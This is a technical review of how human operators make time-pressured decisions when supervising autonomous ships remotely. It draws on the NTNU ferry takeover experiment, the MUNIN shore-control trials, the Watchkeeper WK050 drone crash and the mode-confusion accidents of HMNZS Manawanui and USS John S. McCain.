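An operator who does not recognise an unfamiliar emergency has to reason through it step by step, which is slow. An operator may also mistake it for a familiar situation, which is more dangerous because they then have no reason to ask for help or keep checking. For example, an operator may decide in two seconds that a drifting fishing boat is under way, and confidently wait for it to give way.

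An expert tests one option at a time, so a flaw discovered late leaves little time to try another option. If the captain of Solong told the truth, his only plan depended on manual steering, and when the switch failed he had less than two minutes to think of something else. An officer who had started at 5 miles could have had the same failure and still had time to call an engineer or stop the ship.

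Automation makes it harder to decide under time pressure. A ship that avoids ordinary traffic by itself calls the operator only for situations its designers did not expect it to handle, so the operator gets little practice with ordinary encounters and sees mostly unusual ones. The operator may also recognise less from a control room. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, expects decisions to become harder in remote operation because operators lack the physical cues they would have aboard. An officer who has learned to judge closing speed from a high bridge must relearn this from a camera image.

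Experts may also leave out rare emergencies when they describe their own work. When Wróbel and colleagues surveyed captains, none mentioned fire among the usual reasons for a call to the bridge. Captains mentioned it only when asked about the most stressful call. Designers who ask experienced officers what an operator must be ready for should therefore ask about the most stressful situations as well as the usual ones.

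### The NTNU shore-control experiment

Researchers at NTNU tested several of these pressures together, and two papers analyse the results. Veitch and colleagues report how each condition affected performance. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) uses the collision data to estimate the probability of human error. Both papers draw on the same 32 people, so their agreement is not a replication.

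The participants supervised a simulated copy of milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Sixteen were navigators with Norwegian certificates, 11 of them in the highest class, and sixteen were people who regularly played video games. Each participant completed two interventions, first a handover and then a takeover. The researchers varied five things:

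| Condition | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the hazard to the collision | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Ferries to supervise | One, with fewer than ten other boats about | Three, with fifteen other boats about |
| Warning or decision support | On | Off |
| Monitoring before the hazard | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Participant's background | Navigator | Gamer |

In the collision scenario, the ferry is crossing at 3 knots when it detects a boat 40 metres away. It slows to a stop to let the boat pass, as the real ferry would. This leaves it in the path of a second boat coming along the canal at about 5 knots. The automation can handle one boat but not two, so the second boat will hit the ferry unless the operator presses a button for manual control and steers clear with a joystick. In the sessions with a warning, the operator saw an on-screen request to take control.

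The scenario is a good test of narrowed attention because the automation appears to be handling the first boat well just as the second becomes dangerous. It also resembles the cases of doctors who stop searching once they have made a first diagnosis.

Cheng and colleagues report the following shares of operators who took control before the collision:

| Time and number of ferries | Warning on | Warning off |
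|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, one ferry | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds, three ferries | 100% | 100% |
| 20 seconds, one ferry | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds, three ferries | 75% | 0% |

No operators were late when they had 60 seconds, but all of them were late when they had 20 seconds, three ferries to watch and no warning. A warning made the most difference when the operator had the most to watch.

Cheng and colleagues then tested which conditions affected how many seconds people took to intervene. They counted a difference as significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the condition had no effect, was under 0.05.

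| Condition | p-value | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Under 0.0001 | Yes |
| Warning | 0.0072 | Yes |
| Number of ferries and traffic | 0.0353 | Yes |
| Monitoring time | 0.1561 | No |
| Navigator or gamer | 0.9937 | No |

The difference in how long the two groups took to decide has the smallest p-value, but it is the least informative result. People given 60 seconds can spend 40 of them looking around, so they would take longer than people given 20 seconds even if time pressure did no harm. Car drivers also take longer when they have more time. The share of people in each group who were late is better evidence that 20 seconds is too short.

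The result for the number of ferries is the weakest of the three significant ones. Cheng and colleagues ran five such tests on each of several measures, so a p-value of 0.035 could easily arise by chance. Veitch and colleagues also found worse performance with three ferries, but in the same participants.

### Late decisions and poor decisions in the experiment

Cheng and colleagues combined their results in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that shows how likely each outcome is under given conditions. In this model, the chance of an adequate intervention is 0.69 when operators have 60 seconds and 0.20 when they have 20 seconds. How strongly this suggests that time pressure makes operators perform badly depends on what "adequate" means.

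An intervention was adequate if the operator took control before the collision and, at that moment, both boats were further away than the length of the ferry plus the length of the boat. That distance is 15.4 metres. Each probability is the product of two parts:

| Time available | In time | Far enough away | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 seconds | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

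The second boat covers 15.4 metres in six seconds, so an operator with 20 seconds had to act within about 14 seconds for the response to count as adequate, and an operator with 60 seconds had about 54. Cheng and colleagues call the distance a measure of quality, but it mostly measures lateness a second time. The fall from 0.69 to 0.20 shows that people were running out of time, but it is not evidence that they chose worse manoeuvres.

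What happened after the operator took control is better evidence of how time pressure affects decisions. Cheng and colleagues recorded the ferry's closest approach to each boat. With 20 seconds available, no operator who took control in time then came too close to both boats. With 60 seconds, between an eighth and a sixth did. But the slowest people in the 20-second group had already collided, leaving only the quicker ones to measure, so the experiment doesn't show that pressure improves steering or establish whether hurried operators decide worse.

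The results suggest that taking control is only part of the problem. Averaged over all conditions, the model gives a 12% chance that an operator will handle the ferry adequately after taking control, a 75% chance of inadequate handling and a 13% chance of failure. The standard was strict, since the operator had to stay clear of both boats by the combined length and describe a strategy in an interview afterwards. But three operators took control in time and still collided, and a system that measures only how quickly people press the button would count all three as successes.

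The effect of boredom is less clear. Cheng and colleagues found that monitoring time had a significant effect on several measures, and they infer that long monitoring weakens perception and awareness. But in their figures for closest approach, the people who had monitored longer did better. With 20 seconds, half of those who had monitored for 30 minutes stayed clear of both boats, and none of those who had monitored for 5 minutes did. With 60 seconds, the shares were 33% and 25%. Veitch and colleagues concluded that monitoring time changed how bored people were but had only minor effects on performance. Thirty minutes is also short compared with a watch of several hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about an operator near the end of a quiet night.

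### Weaknesses of the experiment

The experiment counted operators as in time if they pressed the button at any point before the collision, including one second before, when the ferry could no longer have avoided it. Even at its full speed of 3 knots, the ferry takes more than five seconds to move its own length, and in this scenario it started from a stop. The time-budget formula ends at the last effective manoeuvre, so by that measure operators in the 20-second condition had less than 15 seconds. The experiment therefore overstates the share of operators who acted in time.

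The time the operators needed also excluded two common causes of a late response, looking elsewhere and not noticing the alarm. The researchers had told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the request to take control. Operators in a real centre would probably have done worse with the same 60 seconds.

Every participant did the handover before the takeover, so by the second session they had practised with the controls and had good reason to expect trouble. Because practice would help them in the second session whatever its type, the experiment can't show whether operators respond better to a request from the automation than to a hazard they have to spot themselves. The researchers could have avoided this by having half the participants start with the takeover.

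The percentages are based on small numbers of people, and the published counts are inconsistent. If the 32 sessions divide evenly among the eight combinations of time, ferries and warning, each combination has four, and a result of 75% means that one person was late. That would make six late sessions in all, but Cheng and colleagues report ten in which the collision came before the operator took control. They also give the closest-approach results for one of the 60-second groups in sixths, but an even split would produce eighths. This suggests they left out two sessions from that group as well. If they did so because the collision came before the operator took control, the finding that nobody was late with 60 seconds is wrong.

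The combinations may be of different sizes, which would explain part of the gap. The experiment's dataset contains raw results from all 32 trials, so an assessor who wants to rely on these percentages should count the sessions there first.

Navigators and gamers took almost the same time on average (p = 0.99), but this doesn't prove that experience is irrelevant, because groups of 16 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Veitch and colleagues had reported in a 2023 version of their paper that gamers did better in some combinations of conditions. In the published version, they conclude that both groups had useful skills and neither excelled.

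The recognition-primed decision model may explain why the navigators and gamers tied. Navigators learned their patterns on ships that carry on for minutes after an order, so they recognise little when operating an 8.4-metre ferry that stops in a canal and moves by joystick. Gamers practise on something like it every week. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a gamer can learn to work the controls of a small ferry, but it does not justify hiring people without sea experience at a centre that supervises large ships.

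### Supervising several vessels

In the 20-second sessions, an operator with three ferries had to find out which one was in danger before acting. This required switching the main view between ferries while following traffic on a separate map. Going from one ferry to three reduced the share of operators who acted in time from 100% to 75% with a warning, and from 75% to 0% without one. In the 60-second sessions, the number of ferries made no difference to whether operators acted in time.

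A plausible explanation, which fits the gorilla experiment, is that extra ships make the operator spend longer searching. That delay is harmless unless time is short, when it can be fatal. But the sessions with three ferries also had about 50% more boats in the canal, so the heavier traffic may explain some of the effect. The researchers would have needed sessions with three ferries in light traffic to separate the effect of extra ferries from that of traffic.

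The scenario also describes trouble with only one ferry. An operator with several ships will sometimes get a second call while still dealing with the first, and the time available for the second ship runs down meanwhile. If calls arrive independently, the chance of this is:

> chance of a second call = 1 − e^(−(n − 1) × r × d)

where *n* is the number of ships, *r* is the number of calls per ship per hour, and *d* is how many hours each call keeps the operator busy. Suppose each ship calls once every ten hours on average and each call takes ten minutes. With three ships, about 3% of calls overlap with a new one. With ten ships, it is 14%.

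These figures are optimistic because calls are often not independent. Fog in a fjord affects every ship there, and a failed radio link may cut off several ships together. The length of each call matters as much as the number of ships. An operator who oversees three ships and needs 20 minutes per call is as likely to receive a new call while handling another as an operator who oversees five ships and needs ten minutes. A centre that wants to give each operator more ships therefore has to know both how often interventions happen and how long they last.

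### What carries over to larger ships

In the NTNU experiment, 37.5% of operators given 20 seconds were late, averaged over the four combinations. Car drivers take over in under three seconds on average, so 20 seconds would be generous for them.

The main reason is that the two kinds of research time different tasks. *Getting the driver back into the loop* summarises earlier findings that drivers can steady a car within a few seconds in simple traffic, but that their decisions about what to do next in the traffic benefit from more time. A driver who does nothing for ten seconds may leave the road. A ship usually holds its course without help, so the operator can skip steadying it and has to start with the slower task of deciding what to do next.

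The average for drivers comes from a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. Across those studies, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent. They were also faster when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, which supports the suspicion that the fixed order of sessions at NTNU affected the results. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at another task, and faster if the request included a sound or vibration rather than being only visual.

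These effects probably run in the same direction for ship operators, since they involve hands, eyes and ears, but the number of seconds does not carry over. Cheng and colleagues, citing car research, suggest giving operators another activity to keep them alert. The findings limit this proposal, because an activity that occupies the operator's eyes or hands may delay the response to an alarm by more time than the extra alertness saves.

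The small ferry has a similar problem of scale. Nobody was late with 60 seconds' warning, but two 200-metre ships meeting head-on at 15 knots are past their last effective manoeuvre 60 seconds before a collision. The time an attentive person at a console needs to see the problem and take control, which was under a minute in the published results, may carry over to larger ships. A designer has to add the time for the manoeuvre. In the worked example, the two ships have to begin the manoeuvre at 1.5 nautical miles. Allowing the operator a minute adds half a mile, so the alarm would have to sound at 2 miles.

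Based on the captains' estimates, 95% of operators would be ready at 4.4 miles, more than twice the two-mile figure. The difference is partly due to the captains' walk to the bridge and partly due to the ferry operators already watching a simple scene. Two miles is too risky to use as a design figure because, even if nobody in a group of 16 is late, the true share of late operators could be as high as 17%. It is more useful as a lower limit, since this experiment does not support designs that give the operator less than a minute.

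Better figures may come from ships in service. The Lavik–Oppedal contract requires a log of every manual override. If the log also records when each hazard first appeared, researchers could measure how long experienced crews take to override the automation. They would have to allow for the penalties, which give the crews a reason to wait.

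## Missing information in remote supervision, and when to stop looking for more

An operator with poor evidence takes longer to decide and is wrong more often. Operators ashore usually have poorer evidence than an officer on the bridge, even if they have more data, because much of what an officer knows comes from feeling the ship move, hearing the engine and looking out of the window. An operator can make up some of the difference by checking more cameras and instruments, but each check leaves less time to act, so at some point they have to stop checking.

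### What an operator ashore loses

| Loss | Effect on the operator | Step it mainly slows |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of the ship | Cannot feel heavy seas, or how the ship answers a turn | Understanding and deciding |
| Sound, vibration and smell | Misses early signs of a machinery fault | Noticing |
| Wide view from the bridge | Sees less at once, and judges distances and angles less well | Noticing and understanding |
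| Talk with the crew | Has to ask for what a colleague would have mentioned | Understanding |
| Delay on the link | Sees the ship as it was a moment ago | Giving the order and checking its effect |
| Low bandwidth | Gets fewer or blurrier pictures | Understanding |
| Dropouts | Sees nothing, or a frozen picture, and cannot steer | Every step |

The last column is an inference from what each loss removes, not a measurement.

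Mariners call the feel for how a ship is behaving "ship sense", and engineers have a similar feel for machinery. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on visits and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, mostly in Nordic ferry operations. Ship's engineers in the study said they rely on odd sounds and smells, such as burning insulation, to detect a fault before it sets off an alarm. An engineer ashore learns of the same fault only from the alarm, and so has less time to deal with it, even if they respond to the alarm just as quickly.

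Cameras replace only part of the view from on board. In a presentation for the German Aerospace Center, Bokern (2025) describes a test vessel with four cameras, whose remote operator also has an electronic chart and a tool for estimating distances. If four cameras shared the whole horizon and each sent a picture 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel would cover about 1.5 metres at one nautical mile. A 6-metre fishing boat seen from the side would then be four pixels wide, or two if a slow link halved the resolution. The operator might see that something is there, but not whether it is drifting or under way. A zoom camera would help only if the operator already knew where to point it.

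Conversation with the crew is harder to replace. At one operation centre that Man and Persson visited, engineers spent much of their time working out with the crew aboard what had been happening, which would not be possible with a crewless ship.

Link delay matters most when the operator is steering by hand, because they see the effect of each rudder movement late and may overcorrect. Specialists in remote pilotage told Man and Persson that delays beyond about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. Simple course changes seem to tolerate delay better. *Development of Telexistence on a Ship by Using Satellite Communication* (2017) tested a steering system designed to allow for the delay. On a real ship, the system changed course by 20 degrees within 60 seconds and overshot by less than 5%. On a slow link, it is therefore probably safer for the operator to order a new heading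 and let the autopilot move the rudder.

The link can also fail completely, as Man and Persson saw while visiting a remote operation centre. The traffic determines how long a ship can safely go without orders. *Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship’s Collision in Re-Mote Maneuvering of Autonomous Ships* simulated encounters for a 171.8-metre cargo ship and found that the average delay that led to a collision ranged from 0.2 to 8.53 minutes, depending on the encounter. A 12-second outage may therefore be harmless in open water but cause a collision in a close crossing. A frozen picture can be worse than a blank screen because the operator may not realise the picture is old.

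### The MUNIN shore-control trials

The European project MUNIN, which began in 2012, designed a crewless bulk carrier and tested a control room for it in simulators. Each operator watched six ships. Every ship had a dashboard with nine panels, each showing a green, yellow or red flag. An operator who needed help asked a supervisor, who could call in a captain or an engineer.

*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-day trial with four master mariners and one ship's engineer. After about two hours of preparation, the participants took turns as operator, captain and engineer in five scenarios: two engine faults, a ship that failed to give way, heavy weather, and a precise approach to pick up a crew. The researchers filmed each scenario, asked participants to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

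The participants had trouble at every step of the decision. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks, and a participant said they would probably miss any alarm that made no sound. Participants found it hard to check what an alarm meant, and asked for cameras and sound from the ship. The coloured flags did not show how fast a situation was getting worse, and one participant said, "I didn't have the sense of the urgency".

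In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could solve the problem himself and called the captain late. The captain was supposed to make the final decision but knew nothing about the situation, so the team lost more time while he caught up. In the engine scenarios, the operator soon asked for help because he knew he lacked the technical knowledge. Operators had no rule for when to call. A centre could prevent some of this delay by adding one, for example that the operator must call the captain at the first red flag for collision risk.

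Man and colleagues conclude that a control room ashore should not copy a ship's bridge, and that its alarms may have to come earlier. Their trial shows how things can go wrong but not how often, because only one person played the operator in each scenario, the training was short, and faults in the unfinished software caused some of the trouble.

The project's own final report is more positive. MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015), in *D8.8 Final Report Shore Control Centre*, cover three rounds of trials, including one in May 2015 that gave operators several problems at once. Their conclusions on the claims most relevant to emergencies were:

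| Claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| One operator has enough time to understand a sudden danger and steer clear, for example when the other ship is 4 nautical miles away | Not rejected |
| One operator can monitor six ships even if two events happen at once | Inconclusive, provisionally not rejected |
| The support system lets an operator ashore manoeuvre a ship safely and exactly, with a two-second delay | Rejected |

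"Not rejected" means only that the trials gave no clear evidence against the claim. In the worked example of two ships meeting head-on, about 9% of operators were late when the alarm came at 4 nautical miles. A few successful runs would not be enough to tell a system like that from one in which nobody is late.

The rejection of the claim is not clear evidence against remote steering either. MacKinnon and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the operators' unfamiliarity with the ship and the support system's limited functions. The simulator itself also introduced a delay of about two seconds, and they did not test the effect of that delay separately.

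### Measuring what operators know

In the May 2015 trial, participants rated their own situation awareness on ten scales. They gave their highest score for concentration and generally coped well with parallel tasks. These self-ratings are weak evidence about missing information because people cannot report what they failed to notice. People in the ferry simulation who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it would presumably have rated their awareness as normal. A stricter method is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator where each vessel is and what it will do next.

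Later studies have widened the question more than settled it. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (2018) points out that most research on situation awareness treats operators as physically present. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) argues that researchers are wrong to treat situation awareness as a matter only for navigators, since people who monitor machinery lose it too. In its experiment, the same participants tried two systems for supporting awareness of a ship's engine room from ashore.

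Man and Persson's interviews support several MUNIN findings with evidence from working ferries and control rooms. They also describe the carryover effect, which is easy to miss in trials with one ship. An operator who switches between ships may apply what they know about one, such as its battery level or the traffic around it, to another. One centre Man and Persson visited had up to 13 screens at each workstation. However, many interviewees were describing problems they expected in future centres, and the study did not measure how often operators made these mistakes.

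### Seven factors in human-machine decisions

Missing information is only one influence on a remote decision. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *What factors may influence decision-making*, searched four databases for research on how people and autonomous machines make decisions together. They reviewed 65 papers, many of them about aircraft, military systems or control rooms, and identified seven factors:

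| Factor | How it affects the decision |
|---|---|
| Decision support systems | Alerts and recommendations influence what the operator notices and which options they consider |
| Trust | An operator with too much trust checks too little, and one with too little rejects good advice |
| Transparency | An operator who knows what the machine is doing, and why, can judge its advice |
| Teams | Each member needs to know what the others know and intend |
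| Task and role allocation | If it is unclear who does what, the operator and the machine may act against each other |
| Accountability | Operators may have to answer for machine decisions they did not understand |
| Situation awareness | An operator with a wrong picture of the situation is likely to choose a wrong action |

The review found the most links between decision support and situation awareness, which makes sense for remote work because nearly everything the operator knows comes through a display. But these links show which factors researchers discuss together, not which ones delay operators most.

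The evidence on transparency is mixed. In one experiment that Lynch and colleagues describe, pilots trusted an automatic flight planner more when they could see its reasoning and risk assessment, but they accepted fewer of its recommendations. This may be a good result if they were rejecting bad advice. In a study of air traffic controllers, making the system more transparent didn't change how often they accepted its advice. Explanations also take time to read, so designers shouldn't assume they will speed up decisions.

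### The Watchkeeper WK050 accident

Lynch and colleagues apply the seven factors to the crash of a British military drone. On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper WK050 was landing automatically at West Wales Airport during a training exercise, while its crew monitored it from a ground control station. The drone touched down beyond the planned point, but its computer did not register the contact. The automation therefore aborted the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The drone had also veered off the runway and over the grass.

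The pilot saw the drone leave the runway and ordered an abort, four seconds after the automation had started one. Two seconds later, believing that the drone was on the grass, he cut the engine. It was about 12 metres up. It glided across a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond the intended location, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019). The pilot did not need to cut the engine, because the drone was already going around for another attempt.

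The crew's main display showed the correct flight mode, altitude and rate of climb throughout. A caption turned red when the automation aborted the landing, but it was hard to see and made no sound. The crew were concentrating on the video. The drone turns its camera backwards before landing to protect it, so grass filled the screen and the drone still seemed close to the ground as it climbed. Air traffic control then reported that the drone had touched down to the right of the centreline, which seemed to confirm the crew's mistaken impression.

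Once the crew believed the drone was on the ground, their procedures led them to the wrong action. The procedure on both relevant emergency cards was to cut the engine immediately, without first checking that the drone was rolling along the ground. The crew had never practised this combination of events because the simulator could not reproduce it. The control station also held five people instead of the usual three, and the pilots could not always tell who was speaking. When the pilot called for the engine cut, someone behind him repeated the call.

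The pilot's decision fits the recognition-primed model. He judged that the drone had run off the runway and took the usual action for that situation within six seconds of the automatic abort. A later decision would have been better, since the drone was climbing to safety by itself and a glance at the altitude would have shown this.

The accident also shows a risk in the MUNIN participants' request for cameras, because a picture can be more convincing than a number even when the picture is misleading and the number is right. Lynch and colleagues suggest that it might have been better to switch off the aircraft's camera during landing. A ship designer who adds a camera should at least check what it will show when something goes wrong, and display beside the picture any information that could contradict it, such as speed and control mode.

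Lynch and colleagues present the case as a first validation of their model, but it is better read as an illustration because the seven factors are so broad that almost any accident with this many causes would fit them. The Ministry of Defence (2019) also removed some details from the published investigation report, partly to protect a contractor's commercial interests.

### How far aviation evidence applies at sea

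Researchers borrow evidence from aviation because autonomous ships have little accident history. Zhang and colleagues note that this lack of data limits attempts to model the risk, and in 2022 Lynch and colleagues knew of no autonomous-ship accident they could use. The operator's job is similar in both fields, because a drone crew also supervises a highly automated vehicle from a control room and cannot feel it move.

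The same kinds of mistake are therefore likely in maritime operations. An operator could trust a compelling picture over a correct number, or fail to realise that the automation is already dealing with the problem. Even people aboard can misjudge what the automation is doing, as the crew of the navy ship HMNZS Manawanui did before it ran aground in 2024.

The drone timings do not apply directly to ships, because aircraft move much faster and in three dimensions, so drone crews usually have less time to decide. A ship's operator with several minutes could have checked the other instruments and could often have slowed the ship meanwhile, but a drone near the ground cannot safely slow down. The drone is more comparable to a small ferry in a busy harbour, where the operator may have less than a minute.

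### When to act

The WK050 pilot acted too soon and the MUNIN operator called for help too late. A simple calculation shows how an operator might balance the two risks. It assumes that the operator succeeds only if they have diagnosed the problem correctly and there is still time for the action to help:

> chance of success after *t* seconds = (1 − 0.5e^(−t/20)) × (1 − t/60)

The first bracket is the chance of a correct diagnosis. It starts at 50%, as if the operator had to guess between two explanations, and rises quickly, then more slowly. The second bracket is the chance that action still helps, which falls steadily from 100% to zero over a minute. The numbers are invented for illustration.

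A better display would let the operator understand the situation sooner. Changing the 20 in the formula to 5 represents this:

| Time spent looking | Action still helps | Correct diagnosis, poor display | Success, poor display | Correct diagnosis, better display | Success, better display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 92% | 61% | 56% | 82% | 75% |
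| 9 seconds | 85% | 68% | 58% | 92% | 78% |
| 11 seconds | 82% | 71% | 58% | 94% | 77% |
| 20 seconds | 67% | 82% | 54% | 99% | 66% |
| 45 seconds | 25% | 95% | 24% | Over 99% | 25% |

With the poor display, the chance of success peaks at 58% after about 11 seconds of looking. At that point, another second would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by about 2% of its current value and lower the chance that action still helps by the same proportion. Looking any longer reduces the overall chance of success.

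With the better display, success peaks at 78% after about 9 seconds. The operator acts only two seconds earlier but is right 91% of the time instead of 71%. Better information therefore mainly improves accuracy, so a test that measured only response time would miss most of the benefit.

Waiting for certainty is a bad policy with either display. An operator with the poor display who waits to be 95% sure acts after 46 seconds and succeeds only 22% of the time. Being 99% sure would take 78 seconds, by which time the ship is lost. Small errors in timing matter much less, since acting at any point between 5 and 20 seconds lowers the success rate by at most four percentage points.

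The second bracket falls steadily because the operator knows only that the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment within the minute. If the display showed the deadline each time, the operator could keep looking until just before it. Success would then average 84% even with the poor display, compared with 78% from improving the picture. The assumptions favour this result, because giving the order takes time and the automation can't always predict its own deadline. Still, before buying more cameras, a designer with a limited budget should consider showing the time left.

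An operator can also gain time by taking an action that is easy to reverse. If slowing the ship at once extends the available time from one minute to two, the best moment to decide moves to about 22 seconds and the chance of success rises to 68%. This works only if slowing is itself safe. In the NTNU experiment, the ferry stopped for one boat, which left it in the path of another.

The formula treats all failures as equally serious and assumes that a wrong diagnosis always causes one. But a turn to starboard may be right for several diagnoses, so the operator can act without knowing which is true. Cutting an engine in flight is right for very few diagnoses, and the pilot cannot undo it, so it is worth checking first even under time pressure. A remote operation centre could replace the invented diagnosis curve with a measured one by freezing simulated emergencies after 5, 10 and 20 seconds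 and asking operators what is wrong.

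## Mode confusion and how to train against it

An operator can notice a hazard in time, choose the right order and still fail because the control system is in a mode where the order has no effect. This happened to the crews of two naval ships, in 2017 and 2024. Both crews wrongly concluded that their steering had broken down and spent about three minutes responding to the supposed breakdown. Ten sailors died on one ship, and the other sank.

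### Not knowing the mode, and not knowing what it does

Operators can be confused about an automation mode in two ways. They may not know which mode the system is in, for example because they have forgotten that they switched the autopilot back on. Or they may know the mode but not what the system does in it. For example, they may not know that the steering levers have no effect while the autopilot is on. A good display helps operators who have lost track of the mode, but it helps much less if they don't understand the mode, because they can read "AUTO" on a screen and still not know what the system will do.

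Either gap can lead to a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. For example, a driver makes a mode error by pressing the accelerator to go forward while the car is in reverse.

Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user tells them to. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, extended the idea to aircraft automation, which can also change mode when it reaches a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Pilots therefore have to track mode changes that nobody ordered directly. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one, the selection also triggered a descent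 mode with the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

In a simulator experiment, Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots in a Boeing 737-300 with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Only four pilots included this step straight away, and one of them didn't know why it was necessary. Thirteen did not understand how the automatic throttle worked during takeoff. The other three could explain it but did not apply what they knew, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

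The pilots only described what they would do, and in a real takeoff the feel of the levers moving forward might have reminded some of them. Still, 14 of the 20 had considerable experience on the aircraft, and several were surprised by the gaps in their own knowledge. Barshi, writing in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*, cites work from 1989 to 2024 and concludes that people still struggle with supervising automation.

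### Why an emergency makes a mode error worse

A mode error can stay hidden until the operator gives an order. A ship on autopilot holds its course whether or not the officer remembers that the autopilot is on. The officer finds out only when trying to steer, and in an emergency that leaves little time to work out what is wrong.

The first symptom is also misleading. The operator moves a lever and the ship does not respond, as would happen if a thruster had failed. Mariners learn standard responses to a steering failure, so an operator who thinks one has occurred may call the captain, prepare the anchors or try more power. Each response takes time, and some can add to the danger if the system carries out part of the order. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, most pilots managed routine tasks such as changing a route, but had difficulty mainly in unusual situations with little time.

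### The loss of HMNZS Manawanui

On 5 October 2024, HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship with 75 people aboard, was surveying the seabed near a reef off Upolu, Samoa. The ship was driven and steered by two azimuth thrusters, propeller units under the hull that rotate to push in any direction. In manual steering, both thrusters followed the officer's levers. In autopilot, the starboard thruster turned to hold the course while the port one stayed pointing fore and aft.

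The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* used this difference to work out the mode from the ship's voyage recorder, so the times of the mode changes below are inferences. The officer in charge of the ship had a supervisor with him on the bridge.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The officer steers manually onto a heading of 340°, towards the reef |
| 18:13:08 | The ship is back in autopilot |
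| 18:14:47 | The officer orders a turn to starboard, but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm from the electronic chart starts, and nobody comments on it |
| 18:15:57 | The officer tells the supervisor that there is no steering to starboard |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders both thrusters astern at 80% power |
| 18:16:55 | The supervisor calls the captain to the bridge |
| 18:17:20 | The captain arrives and hears that the ship is at full astern and not stopping |
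| 18:17:59 | The ship strikes the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot |
| 18:28:00 | Both thrusters respond |

The ship grounded 3 minutes and 12 seconds after the first order that had no effect. The crew disengaged the autopilot almost ten minutes after the grounding. When they did, they regained control in about 20 seconds, and the recorder picked up someone saying, "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

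The officer had reason to think something had broken. He had turned the ship with the same levers at 18:04 and again at 18:11, and the ship was back in autopilot about two minutes after each turn. When the levers did nothing three and a half minutes after they had last worked, they would have looked faulty. He and the supervisor had also been discussing machinery breakdown drills shortly before the failed turn, which may have made a breakdown the first explanation to come to mind.

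The recorder data suggest that the thrusters responded to his next orders for more power but not to those for a new direction. When he ordered full power astern, they kept pushing the ship ahead, now much harder. At about 18:15 the ship had been roughly half a nautical mile from the reef at 6 knots, or five minutes away at that speed. Because it accelerated, it covered the distance in about three.

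The bridge had emergency cards for a thruster control failure. The first step was to switch from autopilot to manual steering, and if that failed, the second was to take all thrust off the affected thruster. The crew did neither before the ship struck the reef. Following the cards would have worked even though the diagnosis was wrong, because the first step would have given the officer his steering back and the second would at least have stopped him from driving the ship faster towards the reef.

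### The further factors in the final report

The interim report of November 2024 attributed the grounding to human error, mainly the failure to disengage the autopilot. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve further factors that made the grounding more likely, including poor survey planning, missing procedures, haste, distraction, weak supervision and staff shortages. A better survey plan might have given the crew more time to find their mistake by keeping the ship further from the reef or off a heading towards it.

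The factor closest to the mode error is training. The navy required its officers to hold a platform endorsement, a certificate that they understand the systems and handling of the particular ship. The New Zealand Defence Force report describes how this worked in practice:

- The captain had commanded the ship since December 2022 without an endorsement.
- The supervisor had no endorsement either, and had not finished the thruster courses.
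- The officer in charge had one, but the Court found that he was not eligible for it because he had not completed the required courses.
- Nobody had written a definitive list of the qualifications each position needed.

The crew had also planned machinery failure drills for late that morning but did not hold them because the ship was too close to the reef. Seven hours later, they faced what they thought was a machinery failure in the same waters.

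The Court concluded that gaps in training contributed to the grounding, but they do not fully explain what happened. An officer who had completed a thruster course and held a valid endorsement came to the bridge with the captain, and another endorsed officer took over the thruster controls after the ship struck. Even so, nobody suggested taking the ship out of autopilot until 18:27. Both men arrived during the emergency, after others had diagnosed the problem, and a course completed some time ago may not be enough to make someone question the diagnosis.

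### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed from a touch-screen console. The captain saw that he was struggling and ordered a second sailor to take over speed control at the neighbouring station, the lee helm.

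During the transfer, someone moved the steering to the lee helm as well. ProPublica journalists Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision, write that the Navy never established exactly how. The helmsman turned the wheel, saw no response and called out that he had lost steering. The second sailor now had the steering but did not know it. Each sailor's screen showed which station was in control, in green letters slightly larger than ordinary print.

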